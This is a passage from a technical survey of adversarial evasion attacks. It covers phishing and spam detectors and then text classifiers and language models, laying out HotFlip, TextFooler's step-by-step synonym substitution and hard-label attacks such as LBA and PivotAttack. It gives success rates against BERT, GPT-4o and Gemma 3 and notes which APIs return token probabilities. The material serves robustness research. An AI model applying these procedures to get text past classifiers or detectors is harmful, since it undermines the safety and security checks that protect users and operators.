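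This is reasonable evidence that optimised attacks weren't common in phishing at the time, but it can't show that nobody used them. A successful adversarial example may never get into an incident database because the victim may not notice it. The phishing sample contained only pages that the detector was unsure about, so it would probably include attacks that stop just past the decision boundary but not pages that fooled the detector with high confidence. Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

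*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, repeats the claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade detection. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it isn't independent confirmation. It also adds a reason to expect simple attacks in this field. Network traffic features depend on each other in ways an attacker must preserve, whereas image pixels can change independently.

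A 2021 contest suggests that people can evade a detector without optimisation. Participants had to get phishing pages past a detector that they could only query, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners submitted last and the third-placed team first, so the winners may have needed fewer queries because they worked longer. Apruzzese and colleagues criticise research for ignoring such demands on attackers. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from four major security conferences, only three stated the cost of an attack in money, and none counted human effort.

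Real systems are also harder to query than a single model. Facebook's spam detection, another of their case studies, has several layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block attacks that rely on many attempts, and few events reach the deep-learning models at the bottom. The system responds with a delay, so a spammer may not know which message caused the response or which layer reacted.

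Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge can still be worthwhile, because such attackers are the most common. This supports measures that take little effort, such as limiting queries and keeping weights private. It gives less support to hiding or distorting scores, because phishers who rely on old tricks don't look at the scores.

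## The three settings for text and language models

The attacks described so far can change a pixel by an arbitrarily small amount. Words can't be changed this way, because there is nothing 1% of the way from "good" to "bad". *Evasion Attacks* (2026) adds that language models are sensitive to tokenisation, the step that splits a text into words or pieces of words. Changing one letter can change how a word is split, so an edit that looks tiny to a reader may be large for the model.

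### What counts as a small change

The simplest distance between two texts is the number of words that differ, usually given as a share of the text's length. It corresponds to the L0 norm for images, but it is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) note in *HotFlip* that changing one word turns "this was a good movie" into "this was a bad movie", and a classifier should then change its label.

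Attacks on text therefore also limit the change in meaning. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, require that

F(x') ≠ F(x) and Sim(x', x) ≥ ε,

where F gives the predicted label and Sim measures similarity. To compute Sim, they use a sentence encoder, a network that turns each text into a list of numbers, and take the cosine between the two lists. The perturbation budget is then only as reliable as the encoder.

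In an example from *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020), a model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The attack replaced "ski resorts" with "skating resorts" in the second sentence only, and the model no longer classified that sentence as following from the first. This counts as a successful attack, but the new answer is arguably correct, because a statement about ski resorts doesn't imply one about skating resorts.

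### HotFlip: ranking replacements by gradient

HotFlip, Ebrahimi and colleagues' attack, is gradient-level. Its main target reads each character as a list of zeros with a single 1 at that character's place in the alphabet. Replacing character a with b moves the 1 from place a to place b, so the estimated change in the loss J is

∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a.

One forward and one backward pass give these derivatives for every position and character. For a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70, they rank all 13,800 possible single-character replacements.

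The estimate assumes that the slope is constant from a to b, which may not be true. Suppose a classifier represents each word by a single number e, and the margin is 4e² − 1. The current word has e = 1, so the margin is 3 and the slope is 8.

| Replacement word | Estimated margin | True margin |
|---|---|---|
| e = −1 | −13 | 3 |
| e = 0.4 | −1.8 | −0.36 |
| e = 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.44 |

The gradient ranks the first word highest, but substituting it doesn't change the label. Only the second word does, and the attacker has to run the model on the candidates to find that out. With images, the attacker could take a shorter step and recompute the gradient, but a word substitution can't be made smaller.

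HotFlip combines several changes using a beam search, which keeps the most promising partly altered texts (ten in the main experiment) and recomputes the gradient for each before the next change. It fooled a news article classifier on more than 90% of texts while changing at most 10% of the characters, even when success required a confidence of 0.9 in the wrong label. People classified the altered articles with a median accuracy of 85.7%, compared with 87.5% for the originals.

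Replacing whole words was much harder. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only replacements with a similar meaning and the same part of speech. By changing one or two words, they found adversarial examples for only 2% of the film reviews that the model had classified correctly. The gradient was as exact as before, but few of the replacements it could rank met the restrictions on meaning and part of speech.

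### TextFooler: deleting words to see what matters

TextFooler, the attack of Jin and colleagues, is score-level. It works as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the probability of the original class falls. If the deletion changes the label, add the rise in the new class's probability.
2. Take the word with the largest total and collect up to 50 synonyms with the same part of speech.
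3. Query the model with each synonym that keeps the text similar enough.
4. If any synonym changes the label, choose the one that keeps the text most similar. Otherwise, keep the one that lowers the original class's probability most, and go on to the next word.

Step 1 resembles ZOO's pixel-by-pixel differences, but uses a deletion instead of a tiny change. Step 4 is a greedy search that keeps whatever helps. The attack needs few queries compared with image attacks because a text has few parts to test. On film reviews of about 20 words, it averaged 166 queries against BERT, a widely used language model that researchers adapt for classification.

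### Starting from the wrong label

An attacker who sees only labels can't rank words this way, because deleting a single word usually leaves the label unchanged. *TextDecepter* (2020) makes this point and proposes one of the first hard-label attacks on text. A few months later, Maheshwary and colleagues took the same route as the Boundary Attack: start with a text that already fools the model, then bring it closer to the original. They solve

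maximise Sim(x', x) such that x' has a different label from x.

The attacker can compute the similarity without a query and needs labels only to check the condition:

1. Replace random words with synonyms until the label changes, up to 30% of the text.
2. Put original words back, starting with those that restore the most similarity, for as long as the label stays wrong.
3. Improve the result with a genetic algorithm. It keeps a population of altered texts, mixes words from pairs of them, and tries other synonyms. It discards any text that no longer fools the model.

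Maheshwary and colleagues compared their attack with TextFooler on BERT, using film reviews (MR and IMDB), business reviews (Yelp) and news (AG). Before the attacks, BERT classified 86% to 97% of these texts correctly.

| Dataset | Accuracy after TextFooler | Accuracy after hard-label attack | Words changed, TextFooler | Words changed, hard-label attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 11.5% | 7.4% | 16.7% | 10.7% |
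| IMDB | 13.6% | 1.1% | 6.1% | 3.1% |
| Yelp | 6.6% | 5.2% | 13.9% | 6.4% |
| AG | 12.5% | 5.8% | 22.0% | 12.2% |

The attack with less information did better on every dataset. This doesn't mean that scores are useless, because TextFooler never restores a word it has replaced, although an attacker with scores could easily do so. The comparison also didn't control for the number of queries. One round of the genetic algorithm can take about 1,500 queries (30 texts with up to 50 synonyms each), and the attack allows 100 rounds.

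### The same comparison with equal queries

Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave TextFooler and several hard-label attacks, including their own, *LBA*, the same number of queries against BERT. The hard-label attacks all use the same procedure to find a random misclassified text to start from, so they have the same success rate. LBA then proposes one new synonym at a time and uses a query only if the result looks promising, judged by its similarity, its fluency and how often changes at that position have fooled the model before.

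| Dataset and queries | Success, TextFooler | Success, hard-label | Words changed, TextFooler | Words changed, Maheshwary and colleagues | Words changed, LBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR, 50 | 13.7% | 90.7% | 11.4% | 31.0% | 14.0% |
| MR, 150 | 73.2% | 94.6% | 14.9% | 24.1% | 12.1% |
| IMDB, 400 | 40.3% | 87.3% | 3.1% | 22.9% | 4.2% |
| IMDB, 1,000 | 75.0% | 93.3% | 5.4% | 18.8% | 3.7% |

The hard-label attacks fool the model almost immediately and use the remaining queries to bring the text closer to the original. TextFooler uses about 20 queries on an MR review, and over 200 on an IMDB review, before it replaces any words. Measuring success without limiting the number of changed words therefore favours the hard-label attacks. At the smaller query limits, Maheshwary and colleagues' attack changes about three times as many words on MR as it did in the original experiments, and about seven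 times as many on IMDB.

Some of these successes aren't real, because the altered review no longer fits its original label. GPT-4o, as a judge, gave the original label to 91.5% of unaltered MR reviews but to only 66.2% of those that LBA had altered with 50 queries. On the longer IMDB reviews, the figure fell only from 93.3% to 91.9%. Ten volunteers produced similar results for LBA. The volunteers also labeled IMDB reviews altered by Maheshwary and colleagues' attack with 700 queries, and chose the right label for 64.4% of them, compared with 96% for evaluators in the original study.

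*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the original text instead. It keeps a few words fixed, masks others at random, and measures how often the label stays the same. This share is a graded score computed from labels, like the share of noisy copies that Ilyas and colleagues used for images. The attack then replaces the words that keep the label from changing. With 100 queries against BERT, it succeeded on 47.5% of MR reviews and changed 5.9% of the words.

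Liang and colleagues also tested Maheshwary and colleagues' attack, which succeeded on 36.6% of MR reviews with 5.3% of words changed. Guo, Zhong and colleagues report 93.6% for the same attack, dataset and number of queries, but with 27.2% of words changed. Most of the difference in success rate probably comes from how many changed words each team accepted.

### Newer models

These attacks still work on language models used as classifiers. With 50 queries per MR review, LBA succeeded on 89.6% of reviews against LLaMA 2, changing 14.9% of the words, and on 71.7% against GPT-4o, changing 19.8%. Both models are now old, but PivotAttack also succeeded on 62.2% of MR reviews within 100 queries against Gemma 3, a newer open model. Further training on the task makes attacks less successful. On Yelp, it reduced PivotAttack's success against a small Qwen2.5 model from 16.1% to 3.9%.

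A stricter test gave much lower figures. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JevAdvBench*, attacked Jev, a model that answers questions by assigning probabilities to a fixed set of answers. For multiple-choice questions, their score-level search maximises

largest probability of a wrong option − probability of the right option,

which is a version of the margin with its sign reversed. Synonyms changed 9.1% of Jev's correct answers. Character edits changed 24.1%, but successful ones took a median of 578 queries.

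Hu and colleagues counted an edit only if it left the right answer unchanged. Language models reviewed the edits and rejected about 31% of the synonym edits. The review mattered even more for an attack that adds wrong options closely resembling the right one. Without it, the attack's success rate would have been 38.4% instead of 8.3%, mostly because many of the added options were also correct. Because the model can answer the same question differently each time, the team also asked the unchanged questions again, and 0.17% of the answers were wrong. The 9.1% is therefore well above what random variation would produce, but the models and tasks differ too much to attribute the whole contrast with BERT to better models or to stricter counting.

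### Models that write text

A generative language model writes one token at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, so it is in effect a classifier that runs again for every token. Each of the three settings has a counterpart:

- With downloaded weights, an attacker can compute how the probability of a given output depends on the input tokens. As in HotFlip, this gradient can only rank replacements.
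- Through an interface that returns token probabilities, an attacker gets scores. The log-probability of a whole answer is the sum over its tokens.
- Through an ordinary chat interface, an attacker gets only text.

When the task is classification, a language model answers in words that someone has to map to a class, as *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) describes. Open questions have no list of classes to map to. Two summaries of the same article can differ in every sentence and both be right, so a changed output doesn't show that an attack has worked. A separate judge, which can be a person, a fixed rule or another model, has to decide. The "label" is then the judge's verdict, and the measured success rate includes the judge's mistakes.

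Text can also reveal far more than a label. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries up to about 17 bits, compared with at most ten for the label of a 1,000-class image model. A judge that grades outputs from 1 to 10 gives the attacker a rough score even though the model returned none. If the service samples tokens from the model's probabilities, an attacker can also estimate an answer's probability by asking the same question 100 times, with a typical error of up to five percentage points. The boundary between score-level and hard-label attacks is therefore less sharp than for image classifiers.

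### Which services return token probabilities

Guo, Zhong and colleagues justify the hard-label setting by saying that most real services don't return confidence scores. This claim was doubtful for image recognition but has become more accurate for language models.

Google added token probabilities to Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). The interface returned the probability of each chosen token and of its top alternatives. A user later reported that the feature had stopped working on previews of Gemini 3 and 3.1 (*Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*). By August 2026, a reply on Google's developer forum had confirmed that the 3.x models no longer return token probabilities and that this is intended (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*).

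Whether OpenAI's API returns scores depends on the model and its settings. *Using logprobs* (2023) describes an interface that returns a limited number of likely tokens at each position, which corresponds to top-k scores. The reference page *Create chat completion* still lists the option but warns that support varies, particularly for newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. An error message quoted in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reads "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". On GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the option works only with reasoning switched off, which is the default according to *Using GPT-5.4*. Both companies have since released newer models, which may have different rules.

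Even when a reasoning model returns probabilities, they may not help an attacker much. The reasoning has often determined the answer before the model writes it, so the answer's tokens can have probabilities close to 1 whether or not the model could easily have reached a different answer.

### What carries over from images

The ordering of the settings also holds for text, because the argument for it doesn't depend on distance. An attacker with scores can still ignore them and use only the label, whether the inputs are pixels or words. For generative models, the ordering holds only if the attacker with scores also sees the generated text. The margin is still a useful objective, and hard-label attacks can still start from a misclassified input and work back towards the original.

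Estimating a gradient from tiny changes doesn't carry over directly to text. Text inputs turn continuous optimisation into a search over combinations in every setting, whereas *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026) attributes this to seeing only labels. A 20-word review with 50 synonyms per word has about 10^34 versions, and TextFooler has to search among them even though it sees scores.

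Some hard-label attacks on text estimate gradients using the lists of numbers that represent words, then choose real words to match. In a test with 150 queries on MR, Guo, Zhong and colleagues found that two such attacks, TextHoaxer and LeapAttack, changed 15.8% and 14.7% of the words, while LBA, which doesn't estimate gradients, changed 12.1%.

The large difference in queries between settings doesn't carry over to text either. Hiding an image classifier's scores in one case multiplied the median number of queries by more than 200, but on short reviews both score-level and hard-label attacks work with 150 queries. Attackers on text more often lack a replacement that changes the model's answer without changing the correct answer than they lack queries.
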